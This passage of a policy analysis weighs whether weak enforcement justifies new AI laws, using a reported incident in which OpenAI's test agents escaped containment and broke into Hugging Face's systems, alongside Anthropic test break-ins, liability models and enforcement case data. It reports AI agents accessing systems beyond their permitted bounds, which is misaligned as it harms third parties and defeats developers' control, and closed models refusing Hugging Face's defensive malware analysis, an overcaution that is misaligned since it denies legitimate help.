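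The drawback of a broader duty is that agencies could receive many trivial reports. OpenAI says most of its own loss-of-control incidents were low-severity. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers report routine incidents periodically and requiring urgent notice only for the worst.

### The federal proposals

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

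The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the models.

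Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't plan to release the main model, and developers have to test a model before they can get it approved. Stricter approval could lead to more hacking tests, so it would need rules for containing them.

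The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, fits the incident better. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have heard about the agents probing the company's network. But outside involvement doesn't guarantee containment. Anthropic's three break-ins happened in tests run by another firm, Irregular, so the evaluators would have to check the containment as well as the model.

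The draft would also make developers liable for unintended acts by their models against third parties. This addresses the gap in the CFAA most clearly, because liability would not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI had intended the break-in. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy has a similar aim but covers only hacking, and it would add criminal liability.

Europe has no close equivalent to the draft's liability rule. Gori pointed to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but it lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. The directive also compensates individuals, not businesses, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.

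Two narrower proposals deal with agents that are already causing trouble. A kill-switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for using agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Organisations would keep an inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents did. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to meet them.

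Homeland Security could not have used a kill switch during the attack because it could not have known which company to order to stop. Neither Hugging Face nor, by its own account, OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible at the time. The power would have been useful earlier, before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, but only if someone had told the department about the escapes. Good logs might have let OpenAI trace its agents sooner if somebody had been reading them.

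None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had no timetable for their own bills either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not apply for 18 months, though the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

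There is more political support than the lack of votes suggests. OpenAI itself has lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The White House's AI task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but a future president could easily drop that demand.

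### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has spent much of its term trying to stop states from regulating AI. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* explained that the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws could not repeal them, because that power belongs to Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for national rules that would replace state ones, arguing that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China.

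The administration has had more success with informal pressure. Snow (2026), in *Nobody is governing AI*, reports that a White House letter effectively killed a Utah bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans. The bill's Republican sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

The most serious attempt in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released before introducing the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that block.

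The case for one national rule is reasonable, because a developer should not have to work out three different deadlines while it is still trying to stop the damage from an incident. But the federal rule would have to be at least as good as what it replaced. If Congress blocked SB 53 and then left its own regulator without staff, the country would have less oversight than before. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators in September to set a federal minimum and let states go further.

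That view has become more common. Hashim and his colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the three main proposals in December would override stronger state laws.

### Old weaknesses in the new rules

Some of the new rules have the same weaknesses as the old ones. The state reporting laws don't require proof of criminal intent, but they do require deciding whether an incident shows an increased risk of catastrophe, which is also difficult. Regulators also depend on companies to define and measure their own safety. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. A regulator that accepts those choices will find it hard to prove a violation.

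Staffing is a problem too. Before the AI Office gained its full powers, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Ireland's data-protection regulator has almost 300 staff and still takes years over large cases. The AI Act avoids one Irish problem, because an appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a fine. But it adds political pressure from abroad. Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, and the Commission may consider that threat before it fines OpenAI.

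Someone would still have to enforce liability for unintended acts. Hugging Face's decision not to sue suggests that some victims will prefer to stay on good terms with the developer, and if enforcement is left to a federal agency, the next administration can lose interest.

The table shows which instruments provide each function and how much that function would have helped. It omits the Stop Rogue AI Act because voluntary standards would provide none of the five functions.

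| Function | In force or enacted | Proposed in Congress | Effect on the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315, EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | OpenAI reported to the EU; its duty under state law was unclear |
| Inspection | EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act draft, using government staff; FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, using independent organisations | Might have caught the warning signs, if inspectors could see internal tests |
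| Approval before release | None | MONITOR Act; SAFE AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act could block a release | Little, unless it also covered internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Liability for unintended acts | None, though California bars developers from blaming the AI in civil cases | SAFE AI Act draft; Hawley and Murphy's bill for hacking | Would remove the need to prove that OpenAI intended the access |
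| Power to stop a system | EU AI Act, mainly for models on the EU market | Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill; SAFE AI Act draft | Useful before 7 July, if OpenAI had reported the earlier escapes |

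## What explains the differences between the cases

A new law helps only where the old law was the obstacle, so it matters why each earlier case ended as it did. The table compares the main cases. Its years run from the start of the conduct to the conviction, agreement, judgment or fine.

| Case and conduct | Law | Mental element | Fine for a first violation? | Enforcer | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
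| Morris: worm | CFAA | Intentional access | Yes | Justice Department | Conviction, probation, $10,050 | 1.5 |
| Sony BMG: hidden software | Section 5; state consumer-protection law | None | FTC no, states yes | FTC and over 40 states | Orders, refunds, over $4 million | 2 |
| Uber: undisclosed breach | State notification laws | Usually none | Yes | All states | $148 million | 2 |
| Uber: misleading the FTC | Federal obstruction law | Intent | Yes | Justice Department | Non-prosecution agreement, no fine | 6 |
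| Sullivan: the same cover-up | Obstruction and misprision | Intent and knowledge | Yes | Justice Department | Conviction, probation, $50,000 | 6 |
| Facebook: data sharing | Consent order under Section 5 | None | No | FTC | $5 billion | 7 |
| Meta: the same affair | New Mexico consumer-protection law | Judge found intent | Yes | New Mexico | $25 billion, appeal expected | Over 8 |
| Amazon: Prime sign-ups | ROSCA | Knew or should have known, for penalties | Yes | FTC | $2.5 billion | 11 |
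| Meta: facial recognition | Texas biometric law | None | Yes | Texas | $1.4 billion | 13 |
| Google: location data | GDPR | Negligence | Yes | Ireland | €403 million, uncollected | 8 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | CFAA | Intentional access | Yes | Justice Department | No charges announced | – |
| OpenAI: the same break-in | Unfair Competition Law; nuisance | None | Yes, under the first | California | Lawsuit pending | – |

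Every penalty above $100 million came from a civil or administrative case, and only two defendants in the table, both individuals, have criminal convictions. The penalties above $1 billion all took more than six years, partly because violations add up while a practice continues.

A company pays a penalty only if an enforcer finds out what happened, decides to act, and then wins or credibly threatens to. The chances of these steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcers notice half of all violations, act on half of those, and succeed in a tenth of the cases they bring because the law demands proof they can't get. The chance of a penalty is then 2.5%. A better statute that raised the success rate to 80% would raise that chance to 20%. But if enforcers acted on only one in twenty of the violations they noticed, the same statute would raise it from 0.25% to 2%. How much a new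 law would achieve therefore depends on whether enforcers mainly lack adequate law, capacity or will.

### Why famous cases can mislead

Most of the cases in the table became known because something meant to stay secret came out. Cases that are quietly dropped also rarely make the news, unlike record penalties. The table can therefore show that a cause operated in a particular case, but not how common that cause is.

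Corporate Crime Reporter's *UVA Law Professor Launches Corporate Crime Database* described Brandon Garrett's registry of federal corporate prosecutions in 2017, when it held 3,028 cases from the previous 25 years. Private companies, most of them fairly small, pleaded guilty in 89% of their cases, while large public companies did so in only 47%. Most of the other large public companies received deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Garrett said big companies had persuaded prosecutors that a guilty plea would harm the companies in unpredictable ways.

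The gap is large, but it doesn't measure leniency alone. Many of the smallest cases concern environmental crimes, which may be easier to prove than fraud at a multinational. Prosecutors may also offer agreements in weak cases that they would otherwise drop. The registry omits any agreements that remain secret.

Large companies can also pay more in total but less per unit of harm. Suppose a small firm takes $50 each from 1,000 customers and pays $50,000, which is everything it took. A large firm that takes $50 each from 35 million customers and pays $1 billion has paid far more in total, but only about $29 for every $50 it took. Critics could truthfully say that enforcers hit large companies hardest, if they compare totals, or that enforcers let them off lightly, if they compare payments to the harm done.

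### Gaps in the law

The OpenAI case is the clearest example of a statute that does not fit the conduct. Johnson notes that security experts used to complain that the CFAA was too broad, whereas here it seems too narrow. The complaints are connected, because the intent requirement that probably protects OpenAI also protects people who enter a system by accident. A poor fit may also have helped Sony BMG. But poor fit does not explain the Uber case, because the obstruction law covered the company's conduct and prosecutors still chose an agreement. New Mexico also won its $25 billion under a general statute not written for social media.

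Intent is also harder to prove in a large organisation. The owner of a five-person firm probably knows what the firm is doing, while at OpenAI different teams noticed different warning signs. Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals in connection with only 134 (27%) of the 497 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that organisations signed from 2001 to 2018. Since companies almost always admit a crime in such agreements, most of these cases involved an admitted crime for which no individual was charged.

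Knowledge scattered across a company could explain part of this, but so could a lack of effort by prosecutors. In 2015 the Justice Department told prosecutors to concentrate on individuals, and Garrett found no noticeable increase in charges over the following years. Either cases against individuals are difficult or the instruction changed little in practice. Sullivan's conviction fits the scattered-knowledge explanation, because in that case one executive knew all the important facts.

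Penalty rules explain more of the difference between the civil cases than anything else. Facebook's cases are close to a controlled experiment because the company was the same and the alleged deceptions were closely related. Facebook paid nothing to settle the FTC's first privacy case, paid $5 billion when the FTC had an order it could enforce, and faces $25 billion in New Mexico, which can penalise each violation without an order. The comparison is imperfect because New Mexico also went to trial and the FTC did not.

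High maximum penalties are not enough by themselves, however, as the FTC's rare use of ROSCA and Ireland's uncollected fines show. Penalties can also be meaningless when regulators cannot enforce them abroad. For example, doubling Clearview's European fines would change nothing while its money and managers stay in the United States.

Overlapping jurisdictions have the opposite effect, since a company that satisfies one enforcer may still have to face another. If each of the 50 states had a 3% chance of suing over some practice, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would sue is

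1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

In practice, attorneys general copy one another, so the true figure would be lower. Still, having many enforcers helps explain why American states have produced so many of the large penalties, while a single slow regulator can delay a case for all of Europe. It also makes the results more uneven, because residents of one state may win billions while those in a neighbouring state get nothing.

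### Lack of capacity

An enforcer only needs to match what a company will spend on the case, not its revenue, but that can still be a lot. A company facing a $1.4 billion penalty could sensibly spend up to $140 million to reduce its chance of losing by ten percentage points. Ireland's data-protection regulator had €29 million for all its work in 2025, roughly what Alphabet took in every hour in 2024.

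Texas dealt with this imbalance by hiring private lawyers, whose bill for the Meta case alone was about four times the Irish regulator's annual budget.

The SEC is short of staff too. A former SEC lawyer told the International Business Times that the agency had only about 1,000 enforcement officials and could not pursue every violation. Heese, an accounting researcher, cites a 2011 study by Kedia and Rajgopal that supports the "constrained cop" view, in which limited resources affect which targets the agency chooses. Such limits could benefit large technology companies even if every official wanted to pursue those companies.

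Garrett's comparison of two administrations gives some evidence that dedicated staff matter. Corporate criminal penalties fell from $14.15 billion in the last twenty months of Obama's presidency to $3.4 billion in the first twenty months of Trump's first term, leaving out cases filed before Trump took office. The number of public companies that prosecutors took on, excluding financial institutions, fell from 34 to 13. But the number of foreign-bribery cases held steady.

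Garrett attributes this partly to a specialised bribery unit, which had gained ten prosecutors in 2016. The FBI had also created three squads of agents for the same work. But some of the large bribery cases had started years earlier, so the unit's staffing can't fully explain the difference. When the unit shrank in 2025, bribery settlements fell much more steeply than staff numbers, which suggests that priorities had also changed.

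More staff would not have changed every outcome. The FTC could have afforded to depose Mark Zuckerberg in 2019, and Taiwan's regulators changed Meta's conduct with a tiny fraction of the FTC's resources.

Enforcers may lack information more than they lack money. Uber's breach stayed hidden from the FTC for a year, and Meta's estimates of its income from scams stayed private until Reuters obtained them. In the AI cases, even the victims may depend on the developer to learn what happened. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems itself, but it still wanted the full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed to hand over that record by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

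The FTC's success against Amazon supports the same explanation, because the company's own documents gave the agency better evidence than any customer survey could have. An enforcer with a good statute and plenty of lawyers can still lose if the company withholds important messages.

### Fear of harming others

Prosecutors have admitted considering the economic damage a case might cause. In 2012 Lanny Breuer, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said this had to be a factor in deciding whether to charge a bank. Attorney General Eric Holder later told senators that some banks were difficult to prosecute because a charge could hurt the national economy, according to the International Business Times. After criticism, he insisted that no company was above the law.

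That reasoning probably contributes to the difference in guilty pleas between public and private companies. Garrett doubts that it is sound, because large companies have pleaded guilty without collapsing. Regulators often help by agreeing in advance not to withdraw a licence the company needs.

The technology cases show little sign of this fear. Uber's agreement does not mention harm to others, and nobody seems to have thought that a $5 billion penalty threatened Facebook's survival. The fear could matter more for AI companies if governments come to rely on their models, because a prosecutor might hesitate to bring a charge that could disqualify a supplier from public contracts.

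### Political influence and former officials

Most research on political influence concerns securities law, so it can only suggest what happens in hacking or privacy cases. The best-known study, *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014), examined more than 7,300 corrections that companies made to their published accounts between 1996 and 2006. Such corrections often prompt the SEC to investigate. A sample of corrections has a big advantage over a sample of prosecutions because it includes companies that the SEC left alone.

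Correia found that companies with long-standing political connections, built through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC action and paid lower penalties when they did. The International Business Times reported that giving $1 million more over five years was associated with roughly half the probability of prosecution. Hiring lobbyists who had worked at the SEC was associated with a larger reduction than hiring other lobbyists. Correia suggested that the agency might fear for its budget if it pursued politically connected companies.

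This result does not prove that donations bought leniency, because companies that donate heavily may also have better lawyers or make less serious accounting errors. But other studies find a similar pattern. Tulane University's *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* describes research on nearly 40 years of environmental enforcement, in which connected companies faced fewer actions and smaller fines than similar companies without connections. *Negation of Sanctions* found that executives accused of fraud received milder penalties if they had donated more. An extra $10,000 in annual donations was associated with a ban on running companies that was 53 days shorter and a fine that was lower by 1.88% of annual pay, or about $60,000 for the average executive in the study.

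Research on close elections gives better evidence of cause and effect. Wiedemann (2022) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners of state attorney general elections with companies that had donated to narrow losers. Chance largely decides who wins such a race, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Connections to the winner reduced a company's probability of investigation by 3 to 6%. The finding is relevant here because state attorneys general brought many of the cases against technology companies. It may not apply to states where one party wins easily.

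By contrast, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC reviewed the financial reports of politically connected companies more often. These reviews also covered more issues and involved more senior staff. Both sets of findings could be right if early scrutiny leads connected companies to correct problems before they become violations, or if the agency finds it easier to question such companies than to punish them.

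Another suspected cause is that some officials expect to work for industry later. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts from 1990 to 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. If they had been lenient with defendants to please future employers, their cases should have had milder outcomes.

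On average, though, lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in SEC defence got tougher results while still at the agency. A future employer at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the 50th, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of naming the chief executive as a defendant. Ambitious lawyers may be showing their skill to future employers by winning cases, so a ban on moving to industry could weaken enforcement by making the agency job less attractive.

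However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. More importantly, deHaan and colleagues could not see cases the SEC never brought, and a decision not to sue is the favour a company would value most. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

The technology cases are also inconclusive, since agencies dropped cases against some of Trump's donors but not against Amazon. Garrett also found that a change of president need not change much, since corporate fines kept rising steadily when Obama replaced Bush. The effect depends on whether the new administration wants to change course.

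### National competition

Governments may go easier on their own companies than on foreign ones. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2020) found that American bribery enforcement became significantly more likely against foreign companies in the year before an election, but not against American ones. It used the dates and locations of congressional elections, which enforcement officials don't choose, to separate the effect of politics from that of the companies' conduct.

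Garrett's registry showed a similar pattern in 2017, when 22 of the 26 public companies that had pleaded guilty in foreign-bribery cases were foreign. These figures suggest bias but don't establish it, because they omit the number of foreign companies that got agreements instead, and the foreign companies that pleaded guilty may have committed worse offences.

Europe's large fines fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, but most of the largest technology companies operating there are American or Chinese. Ireland's early leniency towards Meta may be a better example of national interest affecting enforcement, even though it favoured a foreign company. American prosecutors' 2026 non-prosecution agreement with Alibaba shows that a Chinese company can receive lenient treatment too.

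### Victims who depend on the company

Hugging Face has business reasons not to sue OpenAI, and OpenAI can offer it things a court would not. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that the CEO, Clem Delangue, wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead of a lawsuit. OpenAI had not agreed to that request when Constantin reported on it in July.

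A private agreement like this could compensate Hugging Face well, perhaps faster than a judgment would. It would do less for everyone else, because it would set no precedent and would not have to include any promise about future tests.

Amazon, by contrast, had little to lose by suing Perplexity, a much smaller company, and it used the hacking law almost at once. Letting victims sue therefore works best when the victim is powerful or has no further business with the defendant. It is less reliable against a company whose products are in high demand.

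### Law, capacity or will

The next table lists the main reason for each lenient or delayed result. Lack of will here means that the enforcer had a usable law and enough evidence to go further but chose not to.

| Result | Main cause | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| No fine for Facebook in its first FTC case | Law | The FTC could not fine a first breach of Section 5 |
| No federal charge against OpenAI | Law, on the public evidence | Nobody has shown that staff intended the access |
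| No charge against Sony BMG | Probably law | Consent and intent were both doubtful |
| Clearview's unpaid European fines | Law | European regulators cannot reach its assets |
| Slow Irish decisions | Capacity | Hospitals waited as long as technology companies |
| Late action on Meta's scam advertisements | Capacity and law | Meta held the evidence, and Section 230 blocks many claims |
| Texas's eleven-year wait to sue Facebook | Capacity or will | The biometric law was already in force |
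| No conviction for Uber | Will | Prosecutors had a case and rewarded cooperation |
| Release of Facebook's executives in 2019 | Will | The FTC had not fully investigated their role |
| Cancellation of the Rytr order | Will | The FTC's majority changed and the statute did not |

Enforcers' unwillingness to act is not always a fault. Leniency towards Uber may have encouraged other companies to confess, and the dissenters in the Rytr case had serious legal objections. But where enforcers were unwilling to act, a new prohibition alone would not have changed the result.

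The three causes also affect one another. An administration that dislikes a kind of case can move the investigators elsewhere, leaving its successor without the capacity to pursue it. Garrett therefore wants corporate enforcement to have its own permanent staff, like the bribery unit and the department's antitrust division. Those units kept bringing cases when others slowed down, although the bribery unit's losses in 2025 show that a determined administration can shrink a specialised unit too.

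Legislators, too, can lack the will to act. The law gives the FTC weak powers over first offenders, and Congress has known about this gap for years without closing it.

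## Does weak enforcement justify new AI rules?

Both camps in the debate over AI regulation use weak enforcement as evidence. People who want new rules say that enforcers have been too soft on large technology companies, so AI needs laws of its own. Their opponents reply that enforcers who neglect the old laws will neglect new ones too. Put bluntly, the first camp's argument has two premises:

1. Enforcers often fail to punish large technology companies that break current law.
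2. When enforcers fail to punish companies under current law, a new law would work better.

If both premises were true, AI would need new law. Cases such as Uber's support the first, but the second is true of only some failures. Most supporters of new rules also make other arguments, which are better.

### The arguments for new rules

One argument for new AI rules is that the federal hacking statute probably doesn't cover harm that nobody intended, such as a break-in that an AI agent commits by itself. Defenders of current law can reply that victims don't need a prosecutor, because they can sue a careless company for negligence.

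Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows why negligence law may not be enough. He imagines a model that malfunctions and keeps entering a company's database. The model damages nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, currently gives the company no remedy. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim because it had to rebuild machines, but the next victim might not. The argument for new rules therefore succeeds, but it supports fixing liability law more than creating a new regulator.

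Another argument is that penalties come too late. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which about 40 other groups signed, warned that Congress had "a narrowing window" to act before an AI disaster did irreversible harm. On this view, rules must prevent disasters that money can't undo. But the threat of penalties can also prevent harm, so the argument works only for harms too large for any realistic penalty to match. The Hugging Face attack was not that large, though it showed that a leading developer could lose control of its agents.

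Supporters also argue that enforcers can't see what happens inside AI companies. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), called for mandatory incident reports and independent safety assessments. Enforcers can already send subpoenas, but only once they suspect something, and California says OpenAI gave it little in response.

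Lawsuits can make this problem worse. Anthropic discovered its break-ins because it chose to check its old tests, and a company that expects to be sued over whatever it finds has a reason not to look. For this reason, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". A legal duty to investigate and report would remove that choice. This is the most persuasive argument for new rules because it would hold even if every enforcer were keen and well funded. However, the duty has to cover models that developers use only internally. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, as saying that most AI regulation leaves these models out.

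The last argument is that a specialised regulator would understand AI better than a judge or an ordinary prosecutor. The Justice Department's foreign-bribery unit is a good precedent, but expertise in AI is unusually concentrated in the companies that develop it. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent groups that test models. Some of these founders probably still own shares in those developers, and their groups depend on the developers for access. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool. It would also need money to pay its experts, which a statute doesn't automatically provide. The FTC could hire AI engineers under its existing powers if it had the budget.

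### Shavell's test for choosing between rules and lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) offers a more systematic way to decide when advance rules are worth having. It compares two ways of preventing accidents: liability, which makes a company pay after it has caused harm, and regulation, which requires specific precautions in advance. The better choice depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

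Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into mathematics. A company spends *x* on precautions, which reduce the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of spending for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

But the company owns only *y*, and there is only a probability *q* that anyone will sue it. It therefore minimises

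*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If *q* is below 1 or the harm exceeds the assets, the company spends too little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI accident would do $200 billion of harm, the developer has $50 billion, and there is an even chance of a successful lawsuit. If the accident happened, the developer could expect to pay $25 billion, an eighth of the harm. Suppose a precaution would cost $100 million and reduce the probability of the accident by one in a thousand. It would prevent $200 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But it would save the developer only $25 million in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

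Applied to AI developers, the four conditions give different answers for small and large accidents.

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is generally a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set the same standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. But developers don't always understand their own risks. OpenAI's leaders missed the importance of several warning signs. Shavell also found that when a regulator knows something companies don't, regulation can correct companies that underestimate a risk. A regulator who received reports from every developer might notice, for example, that agents at several companies were escaping through the same kind of software service.

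A company's ability to pay damages depends on the size of the accident. OpenAI could easily cover Hugging Face's losses, but no company could pay for an attack that shut down a national power grid for weeks. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer already facing a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks, since it has little left to lose and only a great success could save it.

Companies may escape lawsuits over harm done by their AI agents, because victims may not notice a break-in or know which company was responsible. This favours regulation. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that courts can make up for missed lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues successfully, damages of four times the harm make the company's expected payment equal to the harm. But the company is less likely to be able to pay higher damages.

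Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation when risks are small, because a regulator has to inspect companies that never hurt anyone, while courts get involved only after harm. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. A regulator for a handful of AI developers would also be cheap compared with what the industry spends. Employing 300 people at $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year, while the leading AI companies are together spending hundreds of billions.

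Liability could therefore serve much of the purpose of new AI rules in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if the law allowed the claim and the victim brought it. The case for setting rules in advance is far stronger when the potential harm is catastrophic.

An important assumption in the model is that every company obeys the regulation. In practice, a regulator may be as slow or reluctant as a prosecutor. Regulation still has one big advantage, which is that a regulator can fine a company for skipping a precaution without waiting for an accident. In the invented example, if the regulator caught half of all violations, a fine of just over $200 million would make the developer take the precaution. Damages would have to be over $200 billion, four times what the developer owns, to have the same effect.

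### Using both together

Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because fear of lawsuits gives the riskier companies a reason to exceed it. Liability adds nothing only when companies are so unlikely to pay damages that none would do more than the standard requires.

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives another reason for companies to welcome standards. Courts make mistakes, so companies may avoid useful activities for fear of an unpredictable lawsuit. A government can reduce that fear by setting a safety standard and lowering the penalties for companies that meet it, or in some situations exempting them from liability.

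Full protection would be premature for AI. It makes sense only if meeting the standard makes an accident unlikely, and nobody has a tested standard for containing AI agents. A partial reduction would still reward compliance and leave developers a reason to fix problems that the standard doesn't cover.

### The arguments for enforcing current law

The case against new AI rules starts from the fact that most laws don't mention any particular technology. In 2023 the heads of the FTC, the CFPB, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that "claims of innovation must not be cover for lawbreaking" (CFPB,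 2023).

They were right about the laws they enforced, many of which don't require intent. An employer can break federal discrimination law with a hiring test that needlessly screens out far more Black applicants than white ones, even if nobody meant it to. The statement doesn't mention hacking, where intent is the main obstacle, so it isn't evidence that current law covers break-ins by AI agents.

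In a joint agency statement, Chopra and colleagues noted that the FTC had warned companies that they might violate the FTC Act by deploying AI without first taking steps to assess and reduce its risks. On that reading, the FTC could act against some careless developers without any new statute. But the statement had no legal force, and the agencies' leaders have since changed. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination. Existing laws still applied to AI, but federal officials were less willing to use them.

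NetChoice, a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, also argues that existing law can protect Americans. It matches five kinds of AI harm, such as deceptive marketing and deepfakes, with the laws or agencies that deal with them. Most of the matches are sensible, but for bias in policing and sentencing it relies on the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines and has no power over the police. NetChoice's list also omits hacking and loss of control, the harms that current law fits worst.

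Some people in this camp also want to change the law. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the DiploFoundation, argues in CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* that existing laws are enough if governments enforce them. He compares AI developers to a carmaker that blames faulty brakes on a driverless car. Yet he also wants to revise online services' immunity under Section 230, which means he doesn't think existing laws are enough as they stand. The revision may be a good idea, but it would do nothing for Hugging Face, whose complaint is about a break-in.

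### The burden on small firms

Another objection is that new rules would protect big companies from competition. Kahn and Forlini report that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He thought the leading developers wanted rules so complicated that startups couldn't comply. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas likewise argues that varying state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage (Weil, 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*).

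A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs every developer $2 million a year, that is a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million and a hundredth of 1% for one that earns $20 billion. But legislators can exempt small companies, and laws such as California's SB 53 cover only developers of the largest models. This objection to new rules is stronger against the many other state proposals. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. Fewer than 150 became law, and they covered subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decisions, so the total is a poor measure of the burden on any one company.

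Weak liability rules can hurt small firms too. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the underlying model.

New rules could also make it harder for people to defend themselves. During the attack, Hugging Face found that closed American models refused to analyse the malicious code, so it used a Chinese model it could run on its own servers. A law requiring stricter refusals might have left Hugging Face worse off, unlike one requiring OpenAI to contain its tests.

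### Who would pay for better enforcement

The final argument against new rules is that an unwilling or underfunded enforcer will neglect them. The FTC's rare use of its online-subscription law and Ireland's slow privacy cases show that this can happen. But the same problem defeats a proposal to rely on current law, because an agency that won't act or can't afford to will neglect old statutes too. Anyone who wants better enforcement instead of new rules should therefore say where the staff and money will come from.

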